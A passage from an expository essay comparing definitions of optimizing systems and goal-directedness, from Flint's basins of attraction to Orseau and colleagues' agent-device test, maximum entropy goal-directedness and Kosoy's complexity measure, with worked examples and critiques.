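| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 0 | none, since the slope is zero | halts at 0 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 30 | −77.76 | diverges |

From 10, the first step goes down to 6.08, the second to about 5.23, and the estimate then keeps falling towards √2. From 30, the slope is so steep that the first step overshoots to −77.76 and the second to about 1,802, and soon the numbers are too large for the computer to store. The basin ends where a step takes x exactly to −x, which happens when 1.008 − 0.004x² = −1, or x = ±√502 (about ±22.4). Any value further out moves further from zero at every step. Smaller steps widen the basin, and steps a tenth of the size move its edges to about ±70.7.

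Flint writes that the initial estimate can be any number and that the only target configuration is √2. Both claims need arithmetical corrections, but these don't undermine his definition. The target set must also include −√2, and the basin excludes zero, the few values from which a step lands exactly on zero, and everything beyond ±22.4. Changing the estimate can therefore "kill" the process, in Flint's sense of moving it outside its basin, even though the computer is undamaged.

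The program is retargetable too. If someone changes the 2 in the formula for the slope to a 3, it heads for √3.

A definition that requires recovery on the way to the answer excludes some programs that solve optimization problems. For example, the program from the previous section that minimizes (x − 3)² by algebra produces its answer in one go, so it has no running estimate that someone could disturb and the program could correct.

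### Agents as a proper subset

Flint relates his classification of optimizing systems to the work of Eric Drexler, who argues that most economically important AI systems are not agents. Flint considers optimizing systems a narrower class than AI services but a wider one than goal-directed agents. For example, he counts a neural network that identifies faces in images as an AI system, but it falls outside his definition of an optimizing system. Trees meet that definition, but he does not regard them as goal-directed agents. A robot built to move a ball to a certain place is both.

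A tree is not an AI service, so the first half of the ordering cannot be a literal inclusion. The reviewer who objected to the clause about perturbations also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes but is not an agent. A training run is a plausible example. Gradient descent on a neural network's weights can recover from many disturbances to those weights, as the program for √2 recovers from a changed estimate, and few people would call the training run an agent.

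Only the second half of the ordering is relevant to a hierarchy between optimization and agency. According to that half, some optimizing systems are not goal-directed agents, but every goal-directed agent is an optimizing system or part of one.

The ball in the valley is a safer counterexample than the tree to the claim that all optimizing systems are agents, since it satisfies Flint's definition and hardly anyone thinks that it acts. The tree is more disputable. Flint does not count trees as agents, mainly because they cannot be divided into something that optimizes and something that it optimizes, but it is not obvious that an agent needs this division. A tree also grows towards light and drops its leaves as winter approaches, which some people would take as signs of a goal.

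The second claim compares a part with a whole. The robot is an agent, but Flint's optimizing system is the robot, the valley and the ball together. The two become comparable if the claim is read as saying that every goal-directed agent forms an optimizing system when placed in a suitable environment. "Suitable" then needs a definition, because almost any object forms such a system in some environment, as a stone does in a valley. The claim is also hard to apply to agents too incompetent to achieve their goals in any ordinary environment. Flint doesn't define a goal-directed agent, so his essay illustrates the claim without proving it.

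The reviewer suggested defining agency as optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer any of a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas an optimizing system only has to do so in one. This definition makes every agent an optimizing system. The reviewer wanted the learning condition because pandemics and runaway global warming would also count as optimization but need very different remedies from dangerous AI.

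Dovetail, the research group behind *Defining optimization*, arranges the concepts similarly. It accepts that attractors are optimizers, though it considers a simple system with an attractor a dull example of optimization and calls agents the more interesting class. According to Dovetail's *Optimization*, an agent is a special type of optimization process, and agents seem especially dangerous because they are "trying" to make changes, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. Altair describes optimization as the weaker property, and so the one to understand first.

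This is more a research plan than a result. Dovetail says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and *Defining agents* says that the group is still looking for a formal criterion for agents. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to take the wiki's statements about agents and optimization as opinion. *Defining agents* gives the most explicit version of the inclusion, "successful agents are optimizers", which is also more cautious than Flint's. The group hopes to use this to detect agents by detecting optimization first, and one of its research problems, the agent structure problem, concerns a possible way to do so.

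Biologically minded theorists have a related reason not to equate optimization with agency. *A Matter of Time* discusses a tradition, from Ashby (1952) to Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), that identifies agency with robust goal-directedness or self-stabilization. It credits this tradition with drawing attention to how systems compensate for disturbances and reach the same end from different starting points. But if every system in which an observer can find a preferred state were an agent, the word would distinguish very little. The same objection applies to using Flint's definition of an optimizing system as a definition of an agent.

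### How small the target must be

Flint's definition excludes more systems if the target set has to be smaller. He considers the whole universe, which is heading for maximum disorder. Almost all possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin. Flint says that the universe does not qualify, then adds that it might be more accurate to call it an extremely weak optimizing system. If optimization is a matter of degree, the second description is better, and many ordinary objects may also be weak optimizing systems. A metal bar, for example, tends towards an even temperature from a huge range of uneven ones, and still does so if someone heats one spot along the way.

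One could measure a target's smallness with Yudkowsky's formula, taking the basin as the space of possibilities. If a valley is 100 metres long and the ball always stops within the same one-metre stretch, the ball's position has narrowed by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A trivial loop that keeps setting a 64-bit variable to zero scores far higher, at 64 bits, because it takes 2⁶⁴ possible configurations to one. The program for √2 scores less than the loop because it works with numbers of the same length but stops anywhere very near a root. The size of a target relative to its basin therefore does not show how difficult the target was to reach.

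The size also depends on which variables one counts. Flint describes optimizing systems as physically closed, and he analyses the tree as an arrangement of all the atoms in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. At that level of detail, if the whole basin evolves into the target set, the target set must be at least as large as the basin. This follows from Liouville's theorem, by which any set of microscopic states of an isolated system in classical mechanics keeps the same volume as it evolves. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, its position becomes more certain, but its energy warms the ground, and the atoms of warmer ground have more possible arrangements.

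Yudkowsky had made this point about his own measure. If the world's survival depends on a switch, anyone who forces it into the right position must move disorder elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. This counts as optimization because people care about the switch and not the photon. Similarly, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system with respect to its position, but an observer has to choose to describe it by position. Flint's two proposed refinements, an external power source and a time limit, address the separate problem that any sealed system eventually runs down.

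The definition still rules things out, even though it depends on a choice of variables. *Defining optimization* mentions the worry that one can pick any exact outcome after the fact and call it the system's target. Flint's definition prevents this by requiring that the system also reach the outcome from other starting points. Describing billiard balls by their positions does not make them return to the same final arrangement after someone moves one of them. The definition would apply if the target set included every arrangement in which the balls are at rest, but whether that set is small enough is again a judgement.

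Some goals also lack a target set. Someone who wants as much money as possible has no final amount, as Flint notes in his discussion of the liver. Dovetail instead uses an ordering of states, and calls a system optimizing if it moves up the ordering over time. This accommodates goals without an end point, but every system moves up some ordering, such as the one that ranks each state the system reaches above the ones before it. Altair considers this problem solved. Any solution has to restrict which orderings count, just as Flint's definition has to restrict which target sets count.

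### Optimization in the Game of Life

These choices are easier to see in a very simple world, such as John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) looks for counterparts of Flint's examples in this world.

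| Pattern | What it does | Flint's counterpart | Optimizing system, according to Krakovna and Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stays as it is | Bottle cap | No |
| Glider | Travels across the grid | Satellite | No |
| Eater | Destroys gliders that run into it | Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would look for patterns to consume | Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes |

They define robustness by inserting a pattern p into various surroundings. Let C be a set of surroundings and P a set of states of the whole board. Then p is robust for P within C if every board that starts with p in surroundings from C eventually reaches a state in P. An eater is robust in this sense. If the surroundings in C contain only gliders heading for the eater, the eater always ends up alone on the board. Testing this doesn't require interrupting the game, because the gliders that disturb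 the eater are part of the starting position.

The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more a pattern resembles an optimizing system. Krakovna and Kumar consider measuring size by the number of boards in a set, the number of live cells, or the length of the shortest description, but they leave "larger" and "smaller" undefined. Without a measure of size, their formal definition does not yet imply the table's verdicts. A glider is robust within the empty board, where it keeps recurring in the same shape. If a block, which is a square of four live cells, loses any one cell, the next step restores it, so five starting configurations lead to the block: the block itself and the four versions missing one cell. If a live cell is added directly against one side, the whole pattern dies out within four steps. The block is therefore an optimizing system on a literal reading of Flint's definition, but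 its basin is so small that calling it one seems pointless.

The same difficulty led Krakovna and Kumar to correct their post. They had at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells soon die and leave it empty again. They then realized that stray cells also die in the empty areas around any finite pattern, so by this criterion every finite pattern would be an optimizing system. The criterion is too broad unless it also specifies which disturbances matter.

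*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a later paper on Lenia, specifies the disturbance explicitly. Lenia is a relative of the Game of Life that also has self-maintaining patterns. The paper's experiments block out parts of a pattern's surroundings or body and record how often the pattern returns to its usual form. The paper calls the recoveries from a single type of disturbance one slice of the basin, and notes that a complete description of the basin would show every perturbation the pattern can survive. One pattern could then be more robust than another to one type of damage and less robust to a different type, so a single scale of robustness needs a rule for combining the slices.

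Krakovna and Kumar also suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. For example, a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer, can run inside the Game of Life. New input gives it a new target, so its surroundings can redirect it by altering that input. If agents are the optimizing systems that are easiest to retarget, as Flint tentatively suggests, then more agency could come with less robustness. Every agent could still form an optimizing system, but more agency might not always mean more optimization.

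### Verdicts on the six systems

The table applies Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with "own verdict" and "application" used as before.

| System | Optimizing system | Target, or reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes (own verdict) | The ball at the bottom |
| Thermostat | Yes, together with the heating and the room (application) | Temperatures close to the set value |
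| Growing tree | Yes (own verdict) | Any shape of fully grown tree |
| Program for √2 | Yes, running on a computer (own verdict) | An estimate very close to √2 or −√2 |
| Novice chess player | No, if the target is that the novice wins (application) | Experienced opponents win from almost every position |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Depends on the environment (application) | High reward may or may not require steering towards a few states |

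The thermostat's basin, like the program's, has limits. If it is hotter outside than the set temperature, switching off the heating will not cool the room to that temperature.

The novice and an experienced opponent together form an optimizing system whose target is the opponent's victory. If the novice takes back a bad move, the opponent will usually win anyway. Against a weak enough player, the target could be the novice's own victory.

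Freezing a trained policy's weights does not change whether it is part of an optimizing system, since a system can correct for disturbances without learning. A frozen policy that steers a robot back to its charger from anywhere in a building forms an optimizing system with the robot and the building, whether or not it searches internally. A policy rewarded for labelling images correctly does not form one, for the same reason Flint excludes the face-recognition network.

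## Goal-directedness as the best explanation of behaviour

On Flint's definition, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but we can predict where it will stop without supposing that it wants to reach the bottom. Predicting what a chess player will do is much easier if we know that the player wants to win. Some definitions of goal-directedness build on this difference and count a system as goal-directed if a goal is the best available explanation of its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it.

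### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the observer knows about the system's physical make-up. The design stance uses what the system and its parts are for. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, without needing to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer works out what a rational agent in the system's position would believe and want, then predicts that the system will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

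Predicting a system's behaviour from its design takes less effort than predicting it from its physics, and predicting it from its intentions takes less still, but each step requires extra assumptions. A physicist could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the currents in its circuits. A chess player can predict much faster that the computer will capture an undefended queen, but will be wrong if it has a fault or plays badly.

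For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. He therefore counts the thermostat as having them, since an observer who supposes that it wants the room at 20 °C and believes the room is colder will correctly expect it to switch the heating on. He calls it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

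A falling stone is an easier case, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and supposing that it wants to reach the ground does not. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the opposite case. It plays at a high level even without the tree search that the full program adds. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

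Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents, though he thinks calculators and compilers have no goals of their own. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

### Why fitting some utility function is not enough

A natural way to make "it has a goal" precise is to say that the system maximizes a utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that the preferences are not circular. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples would pay a little for each swap, and could end up with the original fruit and less money. Arguments of this kind, often called coherence arguments, seem to suggest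 that any sufficiently capable AI system will pursue goals.

Rohin Shah objected that they suggest no such thing, because any behaviour at all, like that of Hubinger and colleagues' brick, maximizes some utility function. Take any policy and let h* be the complete history of observations and actions that it produces. Then define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The policy receives a utility of 1, and no policy can receive more. If chance affects what happens, the function can assign 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy would choose. It has to score whole histories, because if it gave 1 for each matching action, a system might score higher by once taking an action the policy would not choose, if that kept it running longer.

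AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. In a related discussion, AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which can also be described as maximizing a utility function. Knowing this does not help an observer predict the creature's next twitch.

Shah's argument is valid, and it rules out "maximizes some utility function" as a definition of goal-directedness. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that it is technically sound but argues that it is better to ask whether maximizing a utility function is the simplest explanation of the behaviour. Suppose the creature twitches left or right 100 times with no pattern. Listing the twitches takes 100 bits. Shah's utility function must contain the same 100 bits, and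 adding that the creature maximizes it makes the explanation longer. AlphaGo's network is much shorter to describe by its goal, which takes one sentence, than by its weights, which would fill many volumes.

Shah himself expects a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, since a function that fits into a program must be fairly simple. The simplicity reply extends this reasoning to systems that don't explicitly represent a utility function. It still requires a definition of simplicity and an explanation of how to predict behaviour from a goal when the system sometimes makes mistakes.

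### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's contrast into a calculation. The observer sees a sequence of inputs and outputs and considers whether it came from a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or an agent, which chooses its outputs to serve a utility function in its environment. Their calculation leaves out the design stance.

Let M_d be the probability of the observed outputs given the inputs, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g the same probability averaged over all the agents. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

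P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Each average weights the devices or goals by how plausible the observer found them beforehand. An agent can also make mistakes, choosing one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and a worse one with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so the observer does not need to know how competent the agent is.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated room divided into square cells. A triangle can move up, down, left or right, and the four possible goals are to reach one of four coloured balloons at fixed positions. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the next cell in that direction, which may be empty, a wall or a balloon of any of the four colours. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or more than 10¹⁴.

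Suppose, for example, that the triangle takes six steps to the right through empty cells, straight towards the red balloon. For an agent that wants the red balloon, each step was the single best move, and averaging over ε gives the path a probability of 1/7. Since red is one of four possible goals, M_g is about 1/28 (the other three add very little). The device model has to learn what the triangle does when it has just moved right and the next cell is empty, and it gives the path a probability of 1/84. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 75%.

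Now suppose the balloon is three cells to the right and three cells up, and the triangle takes three steps right and then three steps up. M_g falls to 1/224, because moving up would have been just as good for the first three steps. But M_d falls further, to 1/1400, because nothing in the middle of an empty room would make a device turn. The probability that the triangle is an agent rises to about 86%.

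If the triangle follows the walls instead, the device model explains its path better. On a closed loop in an empty room, each step towards a given balloon has a matching step away from it, so no single goal explains the path well. A device only has to go straight until it meets a wall and then turn. If the balloons are in the middle of a room six cells square, after five laps the device model gives the path a probability more than 10²⁰ times as high as the agent model does.

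The paper's own results follow the same pattern. Going straight to a particular place looked like an agent's behaviour, running in circles looked like a device's, and other paths fell in between. A triangle that switched balloons partway could still count as an agent if it rarely did so.

These probabilities depend on which devices the observer considers. If the devices could also sense the direction of the red balloon, a simple rule would explain a direct path to it about as well as a goal does. Orseau and colleagues discuss including every device that a computer program could describe, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program ℓ bits long. But one such program contains a planner and a goal, so it behaves exactly like an agent. However long the observer watches, the observations can never favour the agent explanation by more than a fixed amount, set by the number of bits needed to describe that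 planner.

A prior that also penalizes slow programs causes the opposite problem. It penalizes planning in a non-agent explanation but not in an agent explanation, so everything may begin to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). A thermostat's behaviour could not show that two is the right factor, but the factor may determine whether a borderline system counts as an agent. They call their definition relative for this sort of reason, since the probability depends on the observer's background knowledge.

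### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A variable's goal-directedness towards a utility function is how much better we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing that function than by guessing at random.

The hypothesis needs a model of how an imperfect optimizer behaves. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This adds no assumption about the system beyond how well it does. For a single choice, such a policy π_β picks each option d with a probability proportional to

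exp(β × expected utility of d).

The number β measures how reliably the policy picks the better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always chooses the best. The score of a policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(d) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the option it takes in each, n is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a uniform guess predicts it.

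In the paper's running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of cells with cheese at one end. It sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. In bits, the average log-probability of what the mouse does is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. A uniform guess scores −1. MEG is the difference, about 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores zero.

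Taking the maximum over β allows for a mouse that sometimes makes mistakes. A hypothesis that the mouse always makes the best move would assign probability zero to a fifth of the mouse's moves, so the average logarithm would be minus infinity and the mouse would score worse than one that moves at random.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG.

- Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, changes nothing. Without the maximum over β, a perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed towards cheese worth 2 than towards cheese worth 1.
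- The score is never negative. It is zero for a uniformly random policy and reaches its maximum, the sum of log n over all decisions, when the policy is the only optimal one.
- The score is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect.

The first property has an odd consequence, because the number can be negative. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because, they say, they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They note that one could instead make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

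If the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. With a large enough class, this brings back Shah's problem, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose target variables that exclude the actions. For the mouse, the target could be whether it gets the cheese. Up to scale, only three utility functions are then possible: cheese is better than no cheese, worse, or no different. This restriction on what goals can be about excludes the twitching creature's utility function, whereas Orseau and colleagues would give that function a low weight for its length.

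The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes pushes it up towards a cliff along the top row. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues raised the policies' chance ε of making a wrong move from 0.1 to 0.9. MEG fell from 2.4 to almost zero for the environment's own reward, and from 26.1 to 0.09 for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

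The gap at ε = 0.1 is surprising, since such a policy makes the best move nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that MEG models a goal-directed system as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies made mistakes equally often everywhere, including next to the cliff. They behaved exactly like an agent in Orseau and colleagues' sense, so the two methods model imperfect pursuit of a goal differently.

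In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues take the first column of scores to show that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization, although the score rises slightly at the end of the column. The other scores stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks strongly directed at those squares alone, which is a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for. In the first row, the score for the best-fitting utility function is lower than that for the true reward, probably because the search for a utility function guarantees only a lower bound.

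MEG also differs from Dennett's idea because it compares a goal with a random guess, whereas Dennett, and Orseau and colleagues after him, compare a goal with a mechanical explanation. A thermostat that always switches correctly gets the highest possible score for keeping the room near the set temperature, however simple its wiring. MEG can therefore show that a goal predicts behaviour, but not that the goal is the best explanation.

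### Kosoy's complexity-based measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, measures how much longer a description of the behaviour has to be than a description of the goal. Her measure of the "agency" of a policy belongs to the mathematical research programme that *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* sets out. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give it as

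g(π) = sup over (u, M) of [ min over π′ of K(π′) − K(u, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that satisfies E_{ξ_M π′}[u] ≥ E_{ξ_M π}[u]. Its terms are as follows.

- π is the policy under examination, and u is a utility function it might be pursuing.
- M is a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer on which one can write programs that describe environments.
- ξ_M is a prior over environments that gives more weight to those with short programs on M. It plays the part of the agent's initial beliefs.
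- E_{ξ_M π}[u] is the utility that π would achieve on average if that prior were correct.
- K(π′) is the length in bits of the shortest program for π′. The minimum therefore finds the simplest policy that does at least as well as π.
- K(u, M) is the number of bits it takes to specify the goal and the machine.
- "sup" (supremum) means that the score comes from the pair of u and M that makes the difference as large as possible.

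If a goal and machine take 100 bits to specify, and every policy that does as well takes at least 1,000, then g is at least 900. Complexity that doesn't help with the goal doesn't raise a policy's score, because the score depends on the simplest policy that does as well, which would leave that complexity out.

Shah's construction scores about zero on this measure. A utility function that rewards one arbitrary sequence of twitches has to specify that sequence, so K(u, M) is about as large as K(π′). A utility function that is always 1 has a very short description, but the simplest possible policy does as well on it as any other. Random policies therefore score close to zero. AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best use of all computable hypotheses about its environment, scores infinity.

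However, program length ignores running time, so it may give strange results for ordinary systems. A short program can in principle play perfect chess by searching every game to its end, though it would take far too long to run. If the goal is to win at chess and the prior strongly favours a world of chess games, this program may be the simplest policy that does as well as a grandmaster's. The grandmaster's score would then be little more than the length of the program. This argument does not apply to AIXI, because no program can compute the best action across all computable environments.

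No general procedure can compute K, and Kosoy's measure also requires comparing every utility function on every universal machine. Xu and Rivera therefore propose a rougher measure. They take the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward function at random and solving for an optimal policy, then divide it by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. A policy that results from one in a thousand reward functions therefore scores about a thousand. To favour simple goals, they can use sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places.

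Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell optimized policies from random ones in randomly generated environments of this size. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed in place, which was less often for optimized policies. They also tested whether such classifiers recognized other kinds of goal-directed policies in a larger simulation of a taxi service, but the results were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera had no independent way to establish which policies were goal-directed, and every test of these measures has this problem.

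### Whether any such measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard aim most of their objections at MEG, using variations on the story of the mouse. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They argue that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues' third property answers much of this, since a mouse that cannot affect whether it gets cheese scores zero for goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so the result shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. Their point is correct but is not a serious objection, because a score of zero means that the goal hypothesis has no predictive power.

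A better version of the objection uses the example of a hungry mouse searching an empty grid. The mouse presumably wants cheese, yet its MEG score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that MEG measures evidence of goals, and that the mouse may have a goal even if its behaviour in the empty grid provides no evidence of one. An observer could get better evidence by putting cheese in the grid.

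One further variation replaces the mouse with a stone, and another replaces the cheese with a black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the third property may deal with the stone, which cannot move. The black hole swallows the mouse whichever way the mouse goes, and they say the verdict depends on how one models the mouse's effect on its utility. But if every move leads to the same utility, the goal gives no reason to expect one move over another, and the score is zero even on a model in which the moves lead through different places. The verdict changes only if the observer also makes the utility depend on those places.

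The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. In general, it is hard to tell whether a system is directed at a state with n features or at a state with those features and one more. Experiments can separate some of these goals. If the mouse ignores a second piece of cheese, for example, it may want only the first. But each experiment leaves other goals that fit the behaviour equally well.

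In CliffWorld, the policy that was optimal for a region of four squares scored 18.9 for the true reward and 35.4 for a narrower goal. A reader of the scores would conclude that it was aiming at a few nearby squares, while its designers would say that any of the four would do. Its behaviour fits both goals, because it never has a reason to go to the further squares. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's environment and observing what it does might separate its true goals from those that merely fit its behaviour. Blocking the nearest squares would be one such change.

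Levine explains that the problem would remain because one cannot recover both a system's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions. Different combinations of the two can produce the same actions. For example, a mouse that runs left may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or it may want to avoid cheese and believe the cheese is on the right.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation adds a second mouse, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. In their model, the arrows between the mice's decisions form a loop, which the diagrams behind MEG don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can partly avoid this problem by measuring one mouse while holding the other's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment.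 The score is still informative, but it describes the first mouse's behaviour towards a companion with that fixed policy, and it may not hold once the companion begins to adapt.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter, partly because the same goal can take very different forms in different systems. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against internal methods in general, because the order of the units in a neural network is often arbitrary, which makes raw weights a poor source of evidence. Xu and Rivera had more success with the activations inside language models, from which they could partly tell whether a model's training signal came from every word or only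 a few. It is debatable whether this difference has much to do with goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework the observer has chosen. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents, though they acknowledge a simulation of how people use AI today may soon be out of date.

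The conclusion is convincing if "objective" means independent of every choice the observer makes, because Orseau and colleagues' probabilities depend on a prior, and MEG depends on which variables count as decisions and targets. But two observers who agree on the grid, the decisions and the utility function must also agree that the mouse scores 0.28 bits, so the score is not a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The granularity problem does more damage to claims about which goal a system has than to claims that some goal explains its behaviour, since any of the competing goals is a good explanation of why a mouse runs to cheese every time.

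### Prediction as an optimizer without internal search

All these definitions use optimization to model behaviour, and the observer does the search. To work out how a triangle whose goal is the red balloon would move, Orseau and colleagues compute the value of each move from each cell. The triangle itself doesn't have to compute anything, so a table with a stored move for every cell would receive the same probability of being an agent if it produced the same moves.

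The intentional stance also suits some real systems that only react to the current position, such as AlphaGo's policy network and the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues. If a system is goal-directed whenever a goal best explains its behaviour, then some goal-directed systems do not search internally, and so are not "optimizers" in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

A system can also search without being goal-directed in this sense. Skalse's linear program solver searches, but when its output controls a simulated world, no simple goal explains what happens there. Saying that the solver aims at the best solution to its linear program makes its own output the target, and Shah's construction was empty because it used targets of this kind.

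Being an optimizing system in Flint's sense is also neither necessary nor sufficient for being best explained by a goal. The ball reaches the bottom of the valley from many starting points, but a mechanical account predicts its path as well as its destination. The novice chess player seldom reaches the target of winning, yet wanting to win explains why the novice captures pieces and tries to avoid checkmate. However, every system with a positive MEG score is an optimizer by definition if "optimizer" means a system whose behaviour an observer can predict by assuming that it optimizes something.

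### Verdicts on the six systems

The table uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison with mechanical explanations and MacDermott and colleagues' comparison with random choice. "Own verdict" and "application" mean the same as before.

| System | Agent rather than device | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No (own verdict, on a falling stone) | High for reaching the bottom, if its direction counts as a decision (application) |
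| Thermostat | Borderline (own verdict) | Maximal for staying near the set temperature (application) |
| Growing tree | Borderline (application) | Positive for reaching light, if its direction of growth counts as a decision (application) |
| Program for √2 | No, narrowly (application) | High for approaching √2, if each step up or down counts as a decision (application) |
| Novice chess player | Yes (application) | Positive for winning, but well below the maximum (application) |
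| Trained policy that no longer learns | Yes for AlphaGo's policy network (own verdict), otherwise depends on the policy (application) | Depends on the policy and the target (application) |

The two results for the ball differ because MEG does not compare the goal with a mechanical explanation. An observer can avoid the high score by judging that the ball never had another option, but that judgement is not part of the measure.

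The goal of reaching light explains which way a tree leans, but rules about how its cells respond to light and gravity explain its shape in more detail. "It is looking for √2" is about as short an explanation of the program as the rule for updating its estimate. The rule is the better explanation because it also predicts each intermediate value and that an estimate of 30 will diverge towards infinity.

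The novice's errors are not strong evidence against the novice having a goal, since both methods allow for imperfect choices. A frozen policy that only labels images scores zero on MEG for any target its labels cannot affect. Kosoy's measure would give the ball, the thermostat and the program for √2 scores close to zero, because a very short description of their behaviour matches their performance.

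## Whether a system must succeed to count as goal-directed

The goal of winning explains a novice chess player's moves well, but the novice loses too often for the game to be an optimizing system with the novice's victory as its target. If both claims are right, Flint was wrong to say that every goal-directed agent is an optimizing system or part of one. Shimi, Campolo and Collman raised this problem in their 2021 review.

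### The competence objection

The argument against Flint has three premises.

1. An optimizing system tends to reach its target from anywhere in its basin of attraction, even when something perturbs it.
2. If an agent counts as an optimizing system or part of one because it is goal-directed, the target must be the agent's own goal.
3. An agent can pursue a goal that it would fail to reach from almost any starting point.

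Some goal-directed agents therefore do not form optimizing systems of the required kind. The premise about reaching a target restates Flint's definition. Flint does not say that the target must be the agent's own goal, but we learn very little from his claim without that requirement. The novice, the chessboard and the clock all belong to an optimizing system whose target is the opponent's victory.

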